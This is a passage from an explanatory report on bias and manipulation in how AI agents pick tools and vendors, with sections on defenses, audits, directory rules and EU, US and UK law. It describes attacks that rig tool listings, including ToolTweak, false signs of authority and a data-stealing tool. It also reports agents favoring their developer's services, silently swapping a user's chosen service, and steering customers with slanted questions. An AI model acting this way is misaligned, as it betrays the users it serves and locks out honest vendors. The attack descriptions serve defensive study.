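A developer who can't change the catalog can try to make the agent more skeptical. In exploratory tests on three kinds of consumer task, Wang gave agents two listings for the same tool, one sales-heavy and one neutral. Some trials added a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing. In others, the system prompt warned that some tools were commercial partners. The table gives the share of trials in which each model picked the sales-heavy listing.

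| Model | No disclosure | "Sponsored" label | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 51% |

The warning had a detectable effect only on Claude. Similarly, telling agents to ignore position did little in the ACES store. The label worked better, but four of the five models still picked the labeled listing more than half the time. These figures are uncertain, since some of the label's effects, including the one on Claude, lose statistical significance when the analysis allows for differences between task types.

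A label can also overcorrect. Both descriptions were of the same tool, so Claude's 34% means it avoided a tool as good as the alternative. If agents penalize labeled listings, a provider that discloses its sponsorship loses calls to one that hides it. Labels, like the ad annotation Pouryousef and colleagues propose, are therefore better for informing users than for making an agent's choice fair.

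### Approved vendors and neutral defaults

A company can avoid much of the problem by limiting its agents to a list of approved vendors. This excludes unknown sellers, so the company doesn't have to rely on the model to resist their manipulation. The company has to review vendors and keep the list current, and good new vendors have to wait for approval. The agent can still favor some approved vendors unfairly.

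The list has to identify providers as well as tools. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) studies cases in which an agent calls the wrong provider's tool because nothing ties the tool's name to its owner. A rule that allows "send_email" would allow any provider's tool with that name, so the harness should check the server's verified owner before making the call.

A user can do the same on a small scale by naming the vendor in the request. For coding agents, an instruction file can list the services a project already uses. After each task, a program should check that the code still uses them, because models sometimes replace a service the user chose.

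The harness maker can also change its defaults. The current ones may be why Claude chose Anthropic's kit far more often inside Claude Code than outside it. The maker could load instructions for rival services alongside its own, or load none until the user or the agent has settled on a vendor. The first option uses more of the model's context, and the second could leave the agent choosing without useful information. Free Systems didn't test changes like these, so a maker would have to measure how they affect the choice of vendor and whether the code works. Neutral defaults won't remove a preference the model learned in training.

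### Defenses against selection attacks

Many security tools for agents look for planted instructions, such as an order to ignore the user. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that a seller can change which option looks best without giving any instruction, so these defenses may have nothing to detect.

Sneh and colleagues instead had the agent's own model paraphrase every tool description in an objective style before choosing a tool. The table gives the average percentage of picks that went to the attacker's tool, where a fair share would be 20%.

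| Model | ToolTweak, no defense | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak adapted to the defense | Fixed sentences, no defense | Fixed sentences, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51 | 33 | 45 | 89 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49 | 30 | 38 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 34 | 47 | 61 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

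Paraphrasing worked well against the crude attack and less well against ToolTweak. An attacker that developed its listing against an agent using the defense regained some of its lost advantage on every model, and all of it on Qwen and Llama. The defense also leaves tool names unchanged, so a tool called "BestWeather" keeps the advantage of its name. Paraphrasing takes extra model calls, though a directory could do it once per listing and store the result.

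Sneh and colleagues also considered filtering listings by *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The attackers' descriptions were slightly more predictable than the originals, but the two groups overlapped almost completely, so any cutoff would also reject honest listings. The attackers' descriptions were also much longer, and combining length with perplexity separated the groups fairly well, though an attacker who learned of such a filter could write shorter descriptions.

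Mo and colleagues tested two defenses against their data-stealing tool. The first rewrote the user's request to remove planted text. It changed the attack's success rate by at most about 5 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. This is unsurprising, since the manipulation was in the tool's listing, not the request. The second added rules to the system prompt telling the agent to reject suspicious tools. These rules lowered the success rate by 0 to 7 points when the attacker knew the agent's area of work, and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't.

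Mo and colleagues conclude that defenses also have to work when the agent calls a tool. For example, a harness could block personal details from leaving the user's computer, whichever tool the agent picked. This would protect the user's data, but it wouldn't return any business to the honest provider.

### Certifying how often an agent chooses well

A defense that stops one attack may fail against the next, so a team may want a statistical limit that covers many variations. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) provides a method that uses trials of ten rounds each. In each round, a language model adds five misleading tools to a catalog of 300, choosing what to try based on the agent's previous pick. The trial counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

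After n trials with s successes, the method finds the success rate p at which so few successes would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from j = 0 to s) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. With 180 successes in 1,000 trials, p is about 0.20, so the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at most about 20%.

The next table gives this upper limit for Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of attack, with and without defenses.

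| Defense | Tools with false signs of authority | Many near-duplicate tools | Tools that request excessive permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Search that removes near-duplicates | 22% | 45% | 67% |
| Monitor for suspicious phrases | 26% | 24% | 82% |
| Prompt that separates trusted and untrusted text | 24% | 27% | 71% |
| Model trained to resist planted instructions | 30% | 33% | 77% |
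| Perplexity filter | 23% | 39% | 68% |

Each defense helps most against the attack it suits, and none raises the limit above 50% for the first two attacks. The ten-round figures understate how well the agent does on a single choice, because one bad pick fails the whole trial. The limit was 81% with no added tools and 50% after one round of tools with false signs of authority. The one-round figure is a fairer measure of the attack's effect on one decision.

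Yeon and colleagues also made sure the shortlist included a suitable tool. This raised the limit for false signs of authority only from 20% to 43%, and they conclude that curating the catalog isn't enough. But their test left the misleading tools on the shortlist, so we can learn little from it about an approved-vendor list, which would remove them.

A team deciding whether to launch an agent needs the corresponding lower limit, because an upper limit can show that an agent is unsafe but not that it is safe. After 950 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower limit would be about 94%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested. The main experiments used open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so a team with a stronger model has to run its own trials.

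### What to log and when to retest

A repair can stop working when a model, a harness or a listing changes. Companies often route their agents' calls through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tool servers and is a convenient place to keep records. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that counts calls and errors for each server. The gateway also records when tool search fails and the model is given every tool instead. Testers need that record because the agent is then choosing from a different list.

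Suppose a provider's share of calls falls from 30% to 15%. If it was on the shortlist for 60% of requests before and is on it for 30% now, the search has probably changed. If it is still on the shortlist for 60% but the agent picks it half as often, the cause is more likely to be the model, the instructions or the listings. Call counts alone can't distinguish these cases, so the log has to contain the full shortlist in order, the text of each listing, the pick, and the versions of the model and the harness. If the harness shuffles the list, the same log can also be used to keep measuring how much a listing's position affects the pick.

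The team can then compare each week's provider shares with those from an earlier period, using total variation distance. With 1,000 independent calls a week spread evenly among five tools, two weeks would differ by about 0.04 on average by chance alone. A distance of 0.10 would be worth investigating, though it might have a harmless cause, such as more requests for a country that one provider covers best.

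To rule that out, the team should rerun a fixed set of test requests whenever the model or harness is updated or a provider edits its listing. One update to Gemini reversed its preference between the rows of a store page, so a pass on the old version doesn't carry over to the new one. Model developers don't always announce updates, so the team should also run a small version of the test on a schedule. It should keep some requests out of all tuning, because an agent repeatedly tuned on the same requests will eventually pass the test even though it's still biased.

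## Checking compliance with directory rules and law

A compliance check should start with the directory's rules. They cover the wording of listings in more detail than the law does, so a provider that calls its tool "world-class" may be breaking them without breaking any law. The directory's owner can also enforce them without going to court, by removing the listing.

### What directories forbid

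OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. Tool names can't be misleading, comparative or overly promotional, and the guidelines give "pick_me", "best" and "official" as examples to avoid. A plugin's description can't compare it with other products or make claims that nobody can verify. Each tool's description must explain what the tool does, when to use it and any relevant limitations. It can't disparage other services or encourage the model to choose the tool over another plugin's. Plugins can't serve advertisements.

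Anthropic's directory policy requires descriptions to match exactly what the software does. It forbids software from interfering with Claude's calls to other tools, or pushing Claude into calling them, unless the user wants this. The policy also excludes software that serves ads, sponsored content or paid product placements, but Anthropic can make exceptions in writing. An auditor should ask whether it has made any, and for whom.

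The table compares the two companies' rules for some things a provider might do.

| What the provider does | OpenAI | Anthropic | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a tool "best_weather" | Banned | No specific rule | Read the name |
| Tells the model to avoid a rival's tool | Banned | Banned unless the user wants it | Read all the text the model sees, including parameter descriptions |
| Promises a feature the tool lacks | Banned | Banned | Send a request that needs the feature |
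| Leaves out a limit of three recipients per email | Banned if the limit is relevant | No specific rule | Compare the listing with the provider's documentation |
| Returns sponsored products | Banned | Banned without written permission | Search saved results for labels and ad links |

Affiliate links are harder to judge because neither company's rules mention them. They made up most of the operators' ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found. A link that earns the operator a commission could count as an advertisement or as an ordinary search result, so the auditor has to ask the directory's owner how it treats such links.

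The rules on praise are also unclear. Anthropic's checklist for developers lists promoting products and services as a reason to reject a description, but it isn't clear whether this covers all praise or only instructions for Claude to promote something. OpenAI bans attempts to influence the model's choice between plugins, but a developer who follows its advice to treat listings like product copy could gradually end up breaking that rule.

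An auditor can judge a doubtful phrase by testing whether it changes the agent's picks and checking whether it tells the agent anything true and relevant. A phrase with no effect can still break OpenAI's rule, because the rule covers attempts.

A directory listing is only weak evidence of compliance. Anthropic scans each new server automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. If a server seems highly useful, Anthropic may later select it for "Verified" review, in which people test every tool, but it cautions that verification isn't a security audit. An auditor should therefore check the current listing, whatever its label.

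### What the rules leave to the owner

These rules bind outside providers, but the directory's owner still decides how to rank the entries, which tools to suggest in conversation and which functions to build into its own products. Anthropic's usage-based ranking can place a tool higher because Claude already tends to choose it, and OpenAI's guidelines contain no formula for deciding which plugins get better placement or proactive suggestions.

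OpenAI also expects plugins to offer functions "not natively supported by the products' built-in capabilities". This keeps out pointless copies of built-in features. But if OpenAI adds a feature that an outside company already sells, that company's plugin could stop meeting the standard, even if it works better than OpenAI's version. An auditor should ask how many plugins OpenAI has rejected or removed for this reason, and compare their performance with that of the built-in features.

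The payment rules can also favor some sellers. Only selected marketplace partners can use OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Other sellers have to send buyers to their own websites, and some buyers may give up before they finish the purchase. A plugin can let existing subscribers use what they have paid for but can't sign up new ones. An established company with many subscribers therefore has an advantage over a newcomer, even if the model treats their listings identically.

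A provider can follow every directory rule and still lose business to the owner's preferences. Whether it has any remedy depends on public law.

### Which laws apply

The main laws differ in whom they bind and what they require.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers | Rank rivals' services as fairly as their own |
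| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Search engines, and marketplaces and app stores that connect businesses with consumers | Explain the main ranking factors, the effect of payment and any special treatment of their own products |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | Mark paid search results and, for services such as marketplaces, explain the ranking |
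| EU Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms, except small companies | Mark each ad, name the party behind it and explain why the user sees it |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Don't deceive consumers; disclose paid relationships clearly where leaving them out would mislead |
| UK consumer law | Businesses dealing with consumers | Treat people fairly and don't mislead them or omit key information |
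| UK competition law | Mainly dominant companies, and those the regulator has designated | Don't abuse a dominant position; follow any specific rules the regulator sets |

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for pages that people read, and it is less clear whether the rules apply when an agent reads the page and makes the choice.

### The EU ban on self-preferencing

On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for ranking its own services above rivals' in Google Search. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google showed its shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently, for example at the top of the page or with better visuals and filters. (The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions on app developers.)

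The full decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), also covers translation, games and other services. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the three things the Commission had to establish:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears alongside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google Search also ranks.
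3. Google treats its own service more favorably.

None of these requires proof that rivals lost traffic, an issue that took up much of the Google Shopping case. An investigator can therefore focus on how the company treats each service.

The Commission's test for a distinct service could apply to AI features. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. A box that lets users compare offers and start a purchase is a different service, and so is one that draws on a preselected pool of sources. For example, the Commission treated games as a distinct service because Google programs its own solitaire game instead of finding one on the web. By the same reasoning, an AI feature that compares flights from a fixed set of data suppliers might also be a distinct service.

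The decision doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and to AI Mode, its conversational search. The Commission was still discussing these proposals when it announced the fine. The Commission had also accepted that Google's planned changes to free shopping, hotel and flight results were substantial progress. Google had 60 days to comply, after which it risked recurring penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Rijo puts the fine at 0.13% of Google's parent company's turnover.

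Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, which bans self-preferencing, could in principle apply to an agent's choice. The Act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants, even when they present only one result. But the ban applies only to those services of a gatekeeper that the Commission has listed. The 2023 list for Google includes Search, Maps, Shopping, Android and Chrome, but not its Gemini assistant. The ban would cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory only if the Commission designated that company as a gatekeeper.

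The ban is less likely to cover coding agents. VIBench found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favors Google's services when it writes code, but a developer who calls Gemini through an API isn't using Google Search, and the model may be choosing from memory without ranking any offers. To challenge that preference, a regulator would probably have to use ordinary competition law and first show that Google is dominant in a relevant market.

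### EU duties to explain rankings and mark ads

The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires companies to describe any different treatment they give their own products, but it doesn't ban self-preferencing. A directory whose plugins sell to consumers resembles an app store, so the regulation may well apply. Auditors can compare the published ranking factors with the results of a test. If the terms list relevance and quality, but swapping the positions of identical tools greatly changes how often each is chosen, the explanation is incomplete. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, so an auditor should confirm which parts still apply.

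The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid placement from consumers. The ban clearly covers a list of headphones with unmarked paid entries, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that reads the list, buys one pair and shows the user only a receipt. A cautious company would disclose the paid placement to the user before the purchase.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires more detail, but it applies only to online platforms, which publish information that their users supply. A public directory fits that description better than an assistant that writes its own answers. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that the EU and US disclosure rules both assume that a person sees the ad with its label. Since an assistant can drop a label that the tool's operator supplied, an auditor should find out which company controlled what the user saw.

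None of these duties to label ads covers a preference learned in training, since a recommendation that no one paid for may not count as an ad.

### US disclosure rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a general ban on deception, so it can act without a special law for AI agents. It has long told search engines to make paid results easy to distinguish from unpaid ones, and it expects endorsers to disclose payments that would surprise readers. An assistant that recommends an expensive flight because of an undisclosed deal with the airline would be an obvious target for enforcement.

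The disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous to the consumer, so a label in text that only the model receives is unlikely to be enough. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough either if the assistant presents its recommendation as independent advice.

These rules concern what consumers are led to believe. They don't require an agent to treat vendors equally, and a company that openly states "We recommend our own services first" may satisfy them. A rival harmed by that policy would have to rely on competition law.

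### UK law and AI agents

The most direct guidance on agents is *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. It explains that a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

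One example in the guidance is a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals that match a customer's preferences. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The results should also match what the customer asked for. This last expectation comes close to regulating the choice itself, because an agent that promises the cheapest deal but picks a sponsor's more expensive one would not meet it, even if the agent disclosed the sponsorship.

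The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) goes further, warning that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. This could cover the assistant in Li's experiment, which asked truthful questions that avoided a rival's main strength, but an investigator would still have to show that the questions left customers worse off.

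These rules became more pressing on November 24, when Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. CMA (2026) said the same day that existing consumer law applies to Muse and similar products. Eight days earlier, the DRCF (2026), a forum of four UK regulators that includes the CMA, had written to ministers about what it expects from companies launching such agents. The CMA can now impose fines for breaches of consumer law without going to court first. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and October.

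UK competition law could apply to favoritism that harms other vendors. *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, argues that a dominant platform or model developer could face a case for designing its agents to favor its own services. The CMA's paper focuses more on steering and on users who can't easily switch agents. The CMA can also set specific rules for companies it designates as having strategic market status. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, a designation that includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

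Business customers have the weakest protection. If a coding agent picks an overpriced database for a company, EU and UK consumer law generally won't help, because the company isn't a consumer. It would have to rely on its contract with the agent's developer or on competition law.

### What should the law require?

People who want stronger rules disagree partly because they are trying to protect different groups. Users want a good product at a fair price and vendors want an equal chance of being picked, but an agent can satisfy either group while failing the other.

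A neutrality duty would forbid an agent from favoring its developer's services without a good reason. Vendors have a strong case for it, since they can't see the harness or retrain the model, and the company that controls both may be their competitor. There are precedents in airline reservation systems and search engines. But neutrality is hard to define when products differ in quality, and a model could keep a learned preference even under procedures that treat all vendors equally. A more workable duty would require a developer to test whether its agent favors its own services, and to justify any large effect with evidence that those services perform better. The CMA argues that sweeping regulation of AI could hold back innovation.

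Disclosure alone would cost less and leave companies free to design their products. Some users may be happy with an assistant that favors its own company's services if they know it does. But users have to see the disclosure and be able to act on it. Labels had an uncertain effect on people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and an agent that shops in the background may never show one. Disclosure would be more useful if developers also published how often their agents pick affiliated services, because researchers, rivals and business customers could use those figures even if most users ignored them.

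A duty of loyalty would require the agent to put its user's interests first, much as a lawyer must for a client. People already expect this when they ask an agent to buy something for them. The duty would also cover tricks that disclosure rules can miss, such as asking a biased question or describing the better product flatly. But a court would need to know what the user wanted, and people often give agents vague instructions. The duty would also do little to protect vendors. If five email services are equally good and cost the same, an agent that always picks its developer's service harms no user, but the other four get no business from it.

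Others would rely on competition between agents. If users can easily leave a biased agent, its developer has a reason to fix it, and regulators don't have to decide what counts as a fair choice. Regulators can help by making it easier to switch. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes binding measures to give rival AI services equal access to features on Android devices. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged the measures in court, arguing that they would weaken privacy and security.

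Competition works poorly when customers can't see the problem. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' test didn't notice when a model replaced a service in their code. Users who do notice and switch to another model may get the same bias. The CMA also warns that people may be reluctant to leave an agent if they can't transfer its memory of their preferences.

Requiring developers to test their agents and publish the results is easier to justify than any one of these policies. Without those results, regulators can't enforce neutrality, and users can't prove that an agent was disloyal or choose a fairer one. Testing costs money, so the requirement makes the most sense for widely used agents whose developers also sell competing services or accept payment from vendors.

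### Evidence to request

An outside auditor can read public listings, save tool results and test a model through its API. Getting other evidence usually requires the company's cooperation or a regulator's legal powers. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the UK data-protection regulator is already asking for technical records, including detailed agent identifiers and tamper-evident logs, which reveal whether anyone has altered them.

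To investigate an agent's choice of tools or vendors, an auditor or regulator should ask for:

- **Decision logs:** a complete record of what the agent saw and picked for each request.
- **Instructions and defaults:** system prompts, built-in skills and the rules for loading tools, with a dated history of changes.
- **Ranking and suggestion rules:** the factors, their weights and any exceptions for the owner's services or partners.
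- **Commercial ties:** sponsorships, commissions, ownership stakes and written exemptions from advertising bans.
- **Listing decisions:** rejected and removed listings with the reasons, especially those that compete with a built-in function.
- **Internal tests:** every measurement of position, wording and affiliation effects, including unfavorable results, and records of what managers did about them.
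- **The user's view:** screenshots or recordings that show which labels, alternatives and prices the user saw before the purchase.
- **Access for new tests:** a way to run the same agent with one influence removed at a time, using requests that the company hasn't seen.
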